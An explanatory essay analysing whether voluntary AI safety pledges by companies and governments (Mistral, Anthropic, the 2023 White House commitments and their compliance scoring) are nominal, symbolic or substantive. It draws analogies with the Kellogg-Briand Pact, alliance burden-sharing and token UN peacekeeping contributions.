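# Symbolic and substantive AI safety commitments: how to tell them apart

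## What makes a safety pledge nominal, symbolic or substantive

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company or government about how it will build, test, release or oversee AI systems to limit the harm they might do. Developers and states have signed many since 2023, at international summits and at the White House, and some companies have made others on their own. Most are voluntary, meaning that nobody has to sign and the text sets no penalty for a signatory that later ignores it. Some still require the signatory to do something expensive that outsiders can check, while others require nothing new and serve mainly to show an audience that something is happening.

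Mistral AI, a French developer, has made pledges of both sorts, or nearly. In May 2024, thirteen months after its founding, Mistral and fifteen other organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) commits each signatory to publishing a *safety framework*, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In the extreme case, signatories will not develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below their own thresholds. These commitments cover only frontier AI, which the text defines as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". (A *frontier model* is, roughly, one at or near the highest general capability reached so far, though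 each pledge defines it differently.) This definition excludes most of what a small company makes. Mistral's models have generally trailed the top American systems, according to Nolan's *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026), so the firm could sign in good faith without taking on any obligation, except perhaps to publish the framework.

Mistral's pledge of 6 October 2026 is more specific. The company announced a preview of Mistral Large 4 and promised to release the weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a model on their own machines, by the end of the month. Until then, it said, cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities would test the model for dangerous behaviour, using a version with fewer restrictions and more cyber capability than the public one. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* gave the release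 date as 27 October, and the weights came out on the 29th. The pledge names a model, sets a period of about three weeks and describes what the testers get, and a state authority that never received access could say so.

The promise is still weak, because the sentence announcing the testing doesn't commit anyone to publish findings or name a result that would hold the release back. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* pointed out that all the test figures released with the weights came from Mistral itself. This matters more for an open model than for a closed one. Mistral's vice president of science told Nolan that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". He meant this as a selling point, but it also means that the weeks before release are the last time a bad finding could change who gets the model.

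### Three terms, and why two of them overlap

A *nominal* commitment requires nothing beyond what the signatory already does, or has conditions that do not apply to it. For example, a firm with no image model "meets" a duty to watermark images. A *symbolic* commitment is one the signatory makes mainly to send a message to an audience, such as voters, investors, prospective staff or another government. A *substantive* commitment requires the signatory to do something burdensome that it would not otherwise do, and is worded so that others can check compliance.

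Nominal and substantive describe what a pledge demands, while symbolic describes what its announcement is for. A pledge cannot be both nominal and substantive for the same signatory, but either kind may be symbolic, so the three terms are not points on a single scale.

Anthropic's promise about outside evaluators is both symbolic and substantive. An *external evaluator* is a person or body outside the developer that tests its models or checks its safety controls. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such evaluators permanent, employee-level access and the right to publish without the company's editorial control. He made the promise in an essay urging the whole industry to slow down, in the same week that one of the company's researchers publicly resigned and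 accused it of gambling with people's lives. The pledge had a large audience, but Anthropic also acted on it. By 15 October six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public, and it keeps customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture off limits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls the commitment excellent but says it has "not entirely survived contact with reality", since evaluators are not getting the full access that Amodei described. That seems fair, though what remains demands enough of Anthropic, and is checkable enough, to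 count as substantive.

Some real pledges also fall into a gap between the definitions. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off training its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported. If so, the delay is costly and therefore not nominal. But the personal blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date and nobody will see the new one. (Its writer does believe that something moved, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.) Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, but this is weak evidence that the announcement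 made up for the cost of the delay, since an index provider was adding the stock at that day's close and index funds had to buy it. A pledge like this is costly by its maker's account and at least partly symbolic, but outsiders can't check its dates and so don't know enough to call it either "substantive" or "empty".

### Safety as a public good

Economists call something a public good when one person can benefit from it without leaving less for others, and nobody can be excluded from it. Safety from an AI disaster is at least partly a public good. If careful developers prevent a catastrophic cyberattack, they protect everyone, including their careless rivals. Each developer would therefore like someone to take the precautions, but would prefer that others pay for them.

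An example with invented figures shows how strongly the *free-rider* problem discourages spending on safety. Suppose five developers can each spend 10 on precautions, and each outlay lowers a shared risk by an amount worth 4 to every developer, including the one that spends. If all five spend, each receives 20 in benefits, for a net gain of 10. But a developer that spends nothing while the other four spend gains 16. Whatever the others do, holding back saves a developer 10 and forfeits only 4. If all five hold back for this reason, each gains 0, which leaves them all worse off than if they had all spent.

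If we add a pledge that costs 1 to sign and brings 3 in goodwill from customers and ministers, everybody gains by signing, but spending is still not worthwhile. The best outcome for a signatory is to spend nothing while the other four spend, which is worth 18. A penalty for breaking the pledge would change this. Not spending saves a signatory a net 6, so a penalty above 6 removes the temptation if outsiders always notice the breach. Weaker checking requires a larger penalty, so if outsiders notice only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 12.

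In practice, the incentive to free-ride can be stronger or weaker than in the example. It can be stronger because developers are racing, so money or time spent on safety can also give a competitor an advantage. In its prospectus, as quoted by Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The incentive can be weaker because a developer benefits directly from some of its own precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says those companies then "become much more interested" in it. If he is right, precautions help with hiring, which offsets some of their burden and weakens the incentive to free-ride. However, this evidence is the recollection of an interested party, and thezvi raises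 the possibility that candidates cite such practices to fit in, which would mislead rivals about what matters to recruits.

A company can make its pledge conditional on its rivals doing the same. This can work, but it can also produce a nominal commitment that looks generous. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's first slowdown pledge, in June 2026, applied only if every rival did the same, and the writer called it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." When a pledge depends on every rival, one refusal releases everyone. A condition that named, say, three competitors and a way to verify what they did would give each of them a reason to join.

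### The main pledges, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: seven American developers make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.
- November 2023: 28 countries and the European Union sign the Bletchley Declaration, by the count in Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*.
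- 21 May 2024: ten countries and the European Union agree the Seoul Declaration, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces.
- 21 May 2024: sixteen organisations sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and more had joined by February 2025 according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
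- February 2025: governments sign a statement at the Paris summit, without the United States and the United Kingdom.
- February 2026: governments endorse a declaration at the New Delhi summit.
- 2 June 2026: a US executive order encourages developers to give 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported.
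- 12 September 2026: Anthropic promises external evaluators permanent access.
- 29 September 2026: President Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary text on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported.

The June 2026 order is strictly an invitation to make a pledge. Developers may decline it, as Newsday (2026) noted.

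### Judging the pledge when the motive is out of sight

The word "chiefly" makes the definition of a symbolic commitment hard to apply, because it refers to a motive and outsiders seldom observe motives. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recounts an exchange in which a critic asked what sort of company Anthropic really is. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had lost it money or time, conceding that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Thezvi accepts that the losses were substantial and sees no nefarious scheme, but suspects that in several cases considerations hidden from the public forced the company to act as it did. Principle, advertising and necessity can all lead to the same decision, and often all three are present.

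Vague wording is also poor evidence of bad faith. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended the loose early frameworks as a sort of minimum viable product that companies would try out, find flaws in and improve. He suggested that critics watch how often companies revise them and whether they settle the questions they had left open. This advice is reasonable, but revision can also remove a promise. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. When it released a third-level model in May 2025, Obsolete found that the current policy gave capability thresholds for level four but lacked the detailed warning-sign tests originally promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.

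A reader can get further by asking about the pledge than by asking about the sincerity of whoever signed it. Five questions do most of the work:

1. What does the wording oblige the signatory to do? One paragraph of the Seoul text has developers explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models, and "not at all" would be a compliant answer.
2. What does the signatory gain? Mistral presents itself as a safer European alternative to American and Chinese developers, Cybernews reported, and it sells to the security teams that its October testing was likely to impress.
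3. What does the pledge cost to make, to fake and to break? CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price on backing down. If a careless developer can make a pledge as cheaply as a careful one, the signature does not help anyone to tell them apart.
4. Who checks it? On 9 September 2026 a coalition of advocates was still asking the White House to publish the framework behind the June order, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Outsiders cannot compare a developer's conduct with terms they have never seen.
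5. What changed afterwards? Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit to open their systems to testing before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had yet to give the British government's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Where conduct does improve after a signature, there remains the possibility that the firms willing to sign were already the more careful ones.

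## Turning the wording of a pledge into items that can be checked

On 21 July 2023, seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies signed a revised text that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models (attack them on purpose to find weaknesses), share information about risks, protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

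A company can keep one clause of a pledge and ignore the next, so a single verdict on the whole pledge would not tell us much. It is better to split the text into items that a company has either met or not met. In the July version, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the commitment on model weights contains three such items: keep the weights in a secure environment, limit access to staff whose jobs require it, and run a programme to detect insider threats. Each item should contain one action, so a clause with "and" usually becomes two items, but a clause with "or" stays as one because the company can choose.

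The reader can then put five further questions to each item. The table answers them for the commitment on marking audio and images.

| Question | Answer in the July 2023 text |
|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Every signatory, including those that make no audio or images |
| What triggers the duty? | Launching a public system within scope, after the company has developed its marking system |
| By when? | No date |
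| What evidence would settle it? | Marked output and a tool that recognises it, but no standard for how "robust" the marking must be |
| How can the signatory leave? | No procedure; companies "intend" to continue until regulation covers the same issues |

Companies agreed to develop a marking system, but the pledge sets no date for finishing it, and only products that they launch after developing it have to carry marks. A company can therefore keep working on its system indefinitely without missing a deadline.

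The terms for ending the commitments are just as loose. The companies only state an intention to keep them until regulations take over, which is weaker than a promise, and the text doesn't specify which country's regulations would count. Ten days after the announcement, Nonnecke (2023) noted in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* that the EU would soon pass a comprehensive AI law. A signatory with European customers could have argued later that this law released it from the American pledge. But the text doesn't require a company to give notice before it stops, so the signatory wouldn't have needed that argument.

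### How a scope clause can empty a pledge

Five of the eight commitments (those on red-teaming, weights, rewards for reporting flaws, marking and public reports) apply only to models or systems "within scope". In July this meant generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models they had to surpass. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out the clause three days after the announcement. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), replaced the industry frontier with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

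The change alters who must do what, even though it looks small. As an example with invented figures, suppose that general ability could be measured on a single scale and that the strongest model released so far scores 100.

| Release | July text | September text |
|---|---|---|
| A company whose best model scores 60 releases one that scores 75 | Not covered | Covered |
| The leading company, whose best model scores 100, releases one that scores 105 | Covered | Covered |
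| The leading company releases a cheaper model that scores 95 and reaches millions of users | Not covered | Not covered |
| A company with an unreleased model that scores 120 releases one that scores 110 | Covered | Not covered |

The first row matters most because a company that stayed well behind the leaders could sign the July text and release one model after another without owing anything under five of the eight commitments. Those five were nominal for that company, even if it signed sincerely. The September wording closes this gap by applying them to each new model that is the company's own best so far.

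The drafters probably didn't intend the difference in the last row. The July text compares a new model with those already released, while the September text compares it with anything the company has "produced". Read literally, the September text lets a developer keep its best model in-house and release its second best without testing it.

Neither version defines "current" or "overall more powerful". If "current" in the July text means July 2023, the pledge covers almost every leading model since then, but if it means the day of release, the pledge covers only models more powerful than any before them. A model may also be weaker than its rivals overall but better at finding security holes, and its developer may then never be obliged to test its cyber capabilities.

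The September text widened the pledge's scope but weakened some of its duties. Signatories now had to examine the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and the passage on sharing information now mentioned "contractual obligations". Companies choose which contracts to sign, so they can narrow that duty themselves. Readers with two versions of a pledge should therefore compare them clause by clause, even when the headline change is an improvement.

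### Thirty items, sixteen companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke all eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven for each commitment. They applied these to all 16 signatories, which gave 480 scores. They accepted as evidence only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, leaving out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They searched by hand and used an AI search tool to find further documents.

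Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They justified this choice partly by the September wording, so a company that signed in July could lose points over a model that the July text did not cover.

The table gives the scores as percentages, mostly from the version in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. "By default" means the company got the points because the commitment did not apply to it.

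| Company | Overall | Securing weights | Marking audio and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83 | 67 | 100 |
| Anthropic | 80 | 67 | 100 by default |
| Google | 77 | 33 | 100 |
| Microsoft | 73 | 67 | 100 |
| Amazon | 67 | 33 | 100 |
| Meta | 67 | 0 | 100 |
| IBM | 53 | 0 | 100 by default |
| Nvidia | 50 | 0 | 100 by default |
| Salesforce | 50 | 0 | 100 by default |
| Palantir | 37 or 47 | 0, or 100 by default | 100 by default |
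| Cohere | 43 | 0 | 100 by default |
| Scale AI | 37 or 40 | 0 | 100 by default |
| Adobe | 37 | 0 | 100 |
| Inflection | 37 | 0 | 100 by default |
| Stability AI | 37 | 0 | 75 |
| Apple | 13 | 0 | 0 |

The mean score is 53.3%, and scores range from 83.3% for OpenAI to 13.3% for Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off. The July 2023 signatories scored higher on average than the September group, though this doesn't necessarily mean that signing improved them. The best-known result is that eleven companies scored zero on securing model weights.

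Each of those zeros means that Wang and colleagues found no published document that satisfied them. The company may still have excellent security that it keeps private. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models, but for most of the other commitments they had not promised to publish anything. They also have a decent reason to say little about how they protect model weights, since a full description would help someone steal them. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had disclosed something on each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without harm. I think the zeros show only that eleven companies gave the public no way to know whether they had kept this promise.

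The scores also don't show what any of these companies does in late 2026. Wang and colleagues posted the paper in August 2025 and revised it that September, but their evidence stops at the end of 2024, and newer models have long since replaced the ones they examined.

### Compliance by default

The commitment on marking audio and images has the highest average score of the eight commitments, 92.2%, and fourteen companies scored 100% on it. Eight of the fourteen did so by *vacuous compliance*: they made no audio or image models, so Wang and colleagues gave them the points automatically. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was still high, at 83.9% according to the paper or 84.4% when recalculated from the individual scores. Adobe earned its 100% with working tools, but Cohere received the same score automatically, so the public learns nothing from it.

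One of the automatic points is also too generous. The last of the text's four parts here is a pledge to work with industry peers, "as appropriate", on a technical framework for distinguishing AI-generated content from other content. A company can do that without an image model of its own. A company without one might reply that taking part was not appropriate, but it would have to make that argument itself.

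Default points also explain why the paper reports two different averages for securing weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body of the proceedings version. With three indicators and 16 companies, there are 48 points available, so the first figure is 8 points and the second is 11. The three extra points come from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which the appendix gives full marks because it does not develop frontier models. The prose still lists Palantir among the eleven companies with zero, which is consistent with the 17% average.

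Neither a zero nor full marks is satisfactory when Palantir has nothing to guard. It would be better to mark those items "does not apply" and leave them out of the count. The average for weights then becomes 8 points out of 45, or 17.8%. Palantir's own score changes more, from the appendix's 14 points out of 30 (47%) to 7 out of 23 (30%), because seven of its points were automatic.

Other figures also differ between versions of the study by Wang and colleagues, so anyone who quotes it should name the version. The mean is 52% on the conference's abstract page, 53% in the preprint's abstract, 54% in the proceedings paper's abstract and 53.3% in that paper's body. The 53.3% figure is the safest because it agrees with the averages the proceedings paper gives for each group of signatories. The preprint's main text gives Anthropic and Microsoft the same 83.3% as OpenAI, but its appendix gives Anthropic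 80%. These discrepancies don't change the broad picture, but a difference of three or four points between two companies is too small to be meaningful.

### How much vagueness a pledge can afford

Two of the researchers scored all 480 items separately before comparing notes, and they agreed on 363 (75.6%). Two people who each awarded about half the points at random would agree half the time, so the scorers were roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement, even though they used the same rubric. The paper calls this substantial agreement. The scorers attributed much of the disagreement to the ambiguity of the commitments and the uneven detail in what companies publish.

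Some of the researchers' scoring decisions show how much the wording left to their judgment. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point, because there was no evidence that they covered misuse, risks to society and national security. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Both decisions follow the rubric, but "protecting children" is so broad that almost any constructive step would satisfy it, and the researchers doubt whether commitments this general are meaningful.

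The commitment to reward people who report flaws caused a different problem because it offered a choice. A company could set up a new scheme of bounties, contests or prizes, or include its AI systems in an existing bug bounty. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator, so Adobe, which had taken the second, scored 50% on a commitment it had arguably met in full. The average across all sixteen companies was 34.4%, but eight had done at least one of the two, so half of them complied with the literal wording.

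Even the facts about a single scheme were hard to establish. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points, citing the company's own 2023 announcement of the bounty. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that a bounty excluding many model issues "arguably complies with the commitment" because the commitment's wording is so vague. Google, Microsoft and Meta all had programmes that technically qualified but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

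Loose wording has a respectable defence. Several people told Transformer that the commitments were a good first step, quicker and more flexible than legislation, and that they let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. The White House also presented them as a first step towards binding obligations. Seven rival companies can agree on a general text within weeks or months, but they might argue for years over how much red-teaming is enough, and a few might then refuse to sign.

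This defence covers some of the vagueness but not all of it. In 2023 nobody knew how to measure whether a model had been tested enough, and the text describes safety evaluation as an open area of scientific inquiry, so it would have been unreasonable to demand a precise standard. But no scientific progress was needed to set a date for the first report, specify what a company must publish, or require notice from a company that wanted to leave. The text also did not specify who would audit the technology, as Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement. The White House could have filled these gaps in the September revision, but instead it changed the scope and added qualifiers.

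Wang and colleagues make three recommendations, each addressing a difficulty they met while scoring. The first is that commitments should be precise, with a specific goal and a statement of what evidence would show that a company has reached it. The details can go in an appendix to keep the main text readable. They also want commitments to fit the company, or at least its place in the supply chain, so that companies without models do not pledge to protect model weights. The White House partly did this in September 2024, when its voluntary commitments on image-based sexual abuse gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit their platforms. This is evidence that voluntary pledges don't have to be uniform and general.

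Finally, the researchers recommend that the public be able to verify what companies have done, for instance through a report six months after signing that lists the actions taken on each commitment. Ideally, the company would also state what it would have done anyway. Anthropic already had a web page matching its commitments to its actions, and the researchers praise the format without endorsing every claim on the page. Self-reporting has limits, but outside scorers can at least dispute a specific claim. Meta, for example, claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, and the researchers disagreed because they counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure.

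The bug-bounty commitment could be made checkable with little extra wording. It might read: "Within six months of signing, the company will pay outside researchers who report ways around the safeguards of its most capable public model. It will publish the rules of the scheme and, once a year, the number of reports it has paid for. It will give 90 days' public notice before closing the scheme." The company could still decide how much to pay and how to run the scheme. A reader could check most of this commitment from the company's website, and a bounty that excluded jailbreaks would clearly fail to meet it.

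## Token contributions to collective security, from the Kellogg-Briand Pact to peacekeeping

A pledge can be short and clear and bind nearly every country in the world, yet impose no burden on its signatories. The Kellogg-Briand Pact, which fifteen governments signed in Paris on 27 August 1928, has two substantive articles. In the first, the parties condemn war as a way to settle international disputes and renounce it "as an instrument of national policy". In the second, they agree to settle all their disputes only by peaceful means. More than sixty countries eventually joined, including Germany, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union.

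The Pact gave its signatories no way to act on a breach. The full text, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Kellogg-Briand Pact 1928* (1928), creates no court and no duty to report, and it doesn't define war or self-defence. The nearest thing to a penalty is a line in the preamble, which says that a state that resorts to war "should be denied the benefits furnished by this Treaty". This would release the other parties from their promise not to go to war with the aggressor, but it would not oblige them to help the victim.

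The Pact therefore falls short of *collective security*, an arrangement in which states agree to treat a threat to one as a threat to all. The League of Nations, founded after the First World War, had at least on paper obliged its members to act against an aggressor. A government could comply with the Pact just by staying at peace, which most governments intended to do anyway. Even a country without an army could do this, and Iceland, which had none, was among the first to join.

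### The politics of the Pact, and whether it mattered

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact to Outlaw War* traces the weakness of the treaty to a diplomatic manoeuvre. In April 1927 Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister, publicly invited the United States to join France in outlawing war between the two countries. He feared another war with Germany, in which France might want to stop neutral countries from trading with the enemy. France could interfere with American trade at less risk if the United States had promised never to fight it. Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state, saw the purpose and opposed the idea. But American peace groups were delighted, and within weeks petitions in favour gathered more than two million signatures.

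Kellogg stalled until December and then proposed that every country sign. Briand had recently won the Nobel Peace Prize, so he could hardly argue against universal peace. Briand's original offer would have constrained the United States in a war that both men could foresee, whereas the universal version was "more a toy handcuff than an iron manacle", in the Council's phrase. It still satisfied the petitioners, and Kellogg, who had tried to avoid negotiating the treaty, received the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

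The US Senate approved the Pact by 85 votes to 1. According to Lumen Learning's *The Kellogg-Briand Pact*, the Senate also adopted an interpretation under which the United States kept its right of self-defence and had no duty to act against violators. The Foreign Relations Committee also counted enforcing the Monroe Doctrine, the American claim to keep outside powers out of the western hemisphere, as self-defence. Senator Carter Glass of Virginia did not want his voters to think he believed the treaty "worth a postage stamp in the direction of accomplishing permanent international peace". Gustavus Quarterly's *FOCUS IN/ON* quotes him and adds that the Senate's next item of business was money for Navy cruisers.

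Japan invaded Manchuria three years after the Kellogg-Briand Pact was signed. According to the National Museum of American Diplomacy, the Pact failed this test because it lacked enforcement and defined legal terms. Lumen Learning notes that governments also began to get around the Pact's wording by fighting without declaring war.

Two Yale law professors, Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, have argued that the Kellogg-Briand Pact changed the world. Jackson, Gorman and colleagues (2019) brought them together with three critics in *Roundtable XXI-15*. Hathaway and Shapiro compiled data on more than 800 transfers of territory between states from 1816 to 2014. They found an average of 1.21 conquests a year before 1928 and only 0.26 after 1948. The area conquered each year fell to about a twentieth of its earlier level.

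The proposed mechanism is non-recognition. After Japan invaded Manchuria, Henry Stimson, Kellogg's successor, told Japan and China that the United States would not recognise any gain made in violation of the Pact, and the League of Nations adopted the same policy. A conqueror whose title nobody accepts has trouble selling what the land produces, so conquest is less profitable than it was.

Stephen Wertheim, a historian, objects that the Pact outlawed all aggressive war, so counting only conquests changes the standard for success. John Mueller, a political scientist, thinks the slaughter of 1914–18 had already turned opinion against war, and the world would look much the same if nobody had signed. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that something can be a real cause even if another would have had the same effect, as when two separate fires burn down one house. According to Duck of Minerva, a blog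 on international relations, the political scientist Dan Altman complained that the standard data on territorial change omit failed attempts to seize land. If so, a fall in successful conquests could partly reflect attackers losing more often.

The dates also fit poorly with Hathaway and Shapiro's claim that the Pact was the turning point. By their own figures, conquest declined only slightly between 1929 and 1948, and the steep fall came after a world war, the founding of the United Nations and the arrival of nuclear weapons. Daniel Gorman's position in the same roundtable, that the Pact was one step in a longer process, fits this timing better. The Pact restrained hardly any governments in the 1930s, but it gave them a text to quote when they had their own reasons to object, and Stimson's note cites it by name.

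### Why small allies give little, and why they give anything

After 1945 governments did commit to defend one another, but they argued over who was paying. Richard Zeckhauser, in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, recalls that in 1965 the United States was bearing a vastly disproportionate share of NATO's cost, although the Soviet Union threatened it less than it threatened the European members. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) concluded that such an imbalance could arise without bad faith. If nations follow their own interests and defence benefits all members at once, an alliance will spend too little in total, and its larger members will pay more than their proportional share.

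An example with invented figures shows why a small ally might contribute nothing to collective defence. Suppose an alliance has one large member and one small one, and each unit of defence costs 16. The first unit is worth about 100 to the alliance, and each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before. The large member receives four-fifths of this value and the small member one-fifth. The large member buys units until its share of the next one no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at 80 units (the next is worth 20, and four-fifths of 20 is 16). Another unit would then be worth only 4 to the small member, so it buys none. If the two had pooled their interests, they would have bought 84 units. The alliance is therefore slightly under-defended, and the large member pays the full cost while receiving four-fifths of the benefit.

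This differs from free-riding among equals, where each holds back and nothing gets done. *Burden Sharing in Alliances*, a set of University of Warwick lecture notes, puts the dividing line at the point where the benefit to a single member exceeds the full cost of defending the region. Beyond that point, that member will defend the region alone if it must. The others know this, which weakens any threat by the large member to stop paying.

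Whether the European allies behaved like this is still disputed. Olson and Zeckhauser's paper became the best-known application of the theory of public goods, yet *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders* (2008) found the meaning of its claim about free-riding still very much in doubt more than twenty years later. Part of the problem is that governments and scholars have mostly compared defence spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). E-International Relations calls that measure questionable because the ranking of countries changes with the method of adjusting for prices. The measure also counts money that a government spends for its own purposes as a contribution to the alliance.

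The theory also predicts contributions that are too small. In the example, the small member should contribute nothing, but small allies do maintain armies and send soldiers abroad. Later economists, notably Todd Sandler, explained this with *joint products*. A single outlay can benefit the whole alliance and also yield a private benefit to the country that makes it. The same battalion may deter a common enemy, guard the country's own coast and help after floods.

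Suppose the small member's first unit of defence also earns it a seat at the alliance's meetings, worth 13, and that further units earn no more seats. The first unit is now worth about 17 and costs 16, so the small member buys only one. The large member may respond by buying 79 units instead of 80, leaving the alliance no stronger than before. The small member's unit is then a *token contribution*, one too small to affect the result, which a state makes to be counted as taking part.

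Joint products also help to explain why troop contributions to UN peacekeeping follow the opposite pattern to the one the 1966 theory predicts. Large, rich countries such as the United States and Japan send only token forces, and the UN relies on a small group of countries, including India, Pakistan and Nepal, for its soldiers. *Broadening the Base of United Nations Troop- and Police-Contributing Countries* (Bellamy and Williams, 2012) puts the UN's payment at $1,028 per soldier per month, which is less than a Western army costs to deploy but can support a poorer state's defence budget. Soldiers also earn allowances and gain experience abroad. Rich countries contribute mostly money, so troop counts understate their overall contribution but do show who bears the danger.

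### Fewer than forty soldiers

*Token Forces* (Coleman and Li, 2022), the fullest study of such contributions, seeks to explain why tiny deployments have become the most common way of taking part in UN peacekeeping even though they do little for a mission's success. The book defines a token force as a national deployment of fewer than forty troops within a larger coalition. Bellamy and Williams's version of this definition exempts specialised units, because a field hospital or a mine-clearing team of thirty people can add a great deal.

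Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since a country that sends 41 soldiers has hardly done more than one that sends 39. But researchers can apply it to the UN's personnel records without guessing at a government's motives.

Coleman and Li built a dataset of UN contributions running to 2018. According to a review by Han Dorussen, they also drew on 203 interviews with UN officials, peacekeepers and people who had served with NATO, mainly in its Afghan operation. In UBC Political Science's *Q&A with Prof. Katharina Coleman & Prof. Xiaojun Li on new book*, they say that most of the growth in token forces came between 1999 and 2005, and that these forces have made up around 60% of contributions since then.

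In an earlier count, Coleman found that 220 (68%) of the 322 national contributions to UN missions in August 2011 had fewer than forty troops, and 179 had fewer than ten. Bellamy and Williams, who report the count, say that the UN then needed some 120,000 peacekeepers. Even at the maximum size for their categories, the 220 token forces together would have come to about 3,200 people, less than 3% of that number. Losing all 220 would therefore have had little effect on the UN's strength in the field.

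Poverty does not explain these token contributions. Only 8% of contributing countries took part in just one mission, and the rest usually split tiny deployments among several. A government with sixty soldiers to spare could send one or two useful platoons to a single mission, but by sending ten soldiers to each of six missions, it can be present in all of them.

#### What governments gain

According to Coleman and Li, citizens tend to like UN peacekeeping and want their country to contribute. Policymakers, especially in Europe and North America, fear losing this support if deployments are large or dangerous, and they may prefer to save their troops for NATO. A token force lets them truthfully tell voters that the country takes part. It also makes the country visible abroad, because UN operations still have considerable legitimacy and many states prefer a small presence to none.

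Contributors also get more practical rewards. Bellamy and Williams list privileged information about the mission, the right to attend meetings on it and membership of the General Assembly's committee on peacekeeping. A country may also place an officer in an influential post at headquarters. A government gets most of these benefits by sending a few people, and sending five hundred more adds little, as with the seat in the example above.

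Some governments may use a token force as a trial run before sending more, which would be a good reason to welcome it. But little pushes them to do so. Officials told researchers that nobody seriously asked their governments to contribute more, and past proposals to make election to the Security Council depend on a country's contributions failed. The steady 60% share since 2005 also suggests that few countries go on to send larger forces, though newcomers could be replacing those that do.

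#### Why the UN accepts them

The UN accepts forces it can barely use. Coleman and Li see this as an unintended consequence of a widely approved norm that states should use military force together rather than alone. A mission with thirty countries appears to have broader international support than one with three, so whoever assembles it has a reason to accept a country that brings almost nothing. Once governments learned that they could make token contributions, more of them did. UN officials adapted and now steer many token contributors into posts as staff officers or military observers, where a single person can be of some use.

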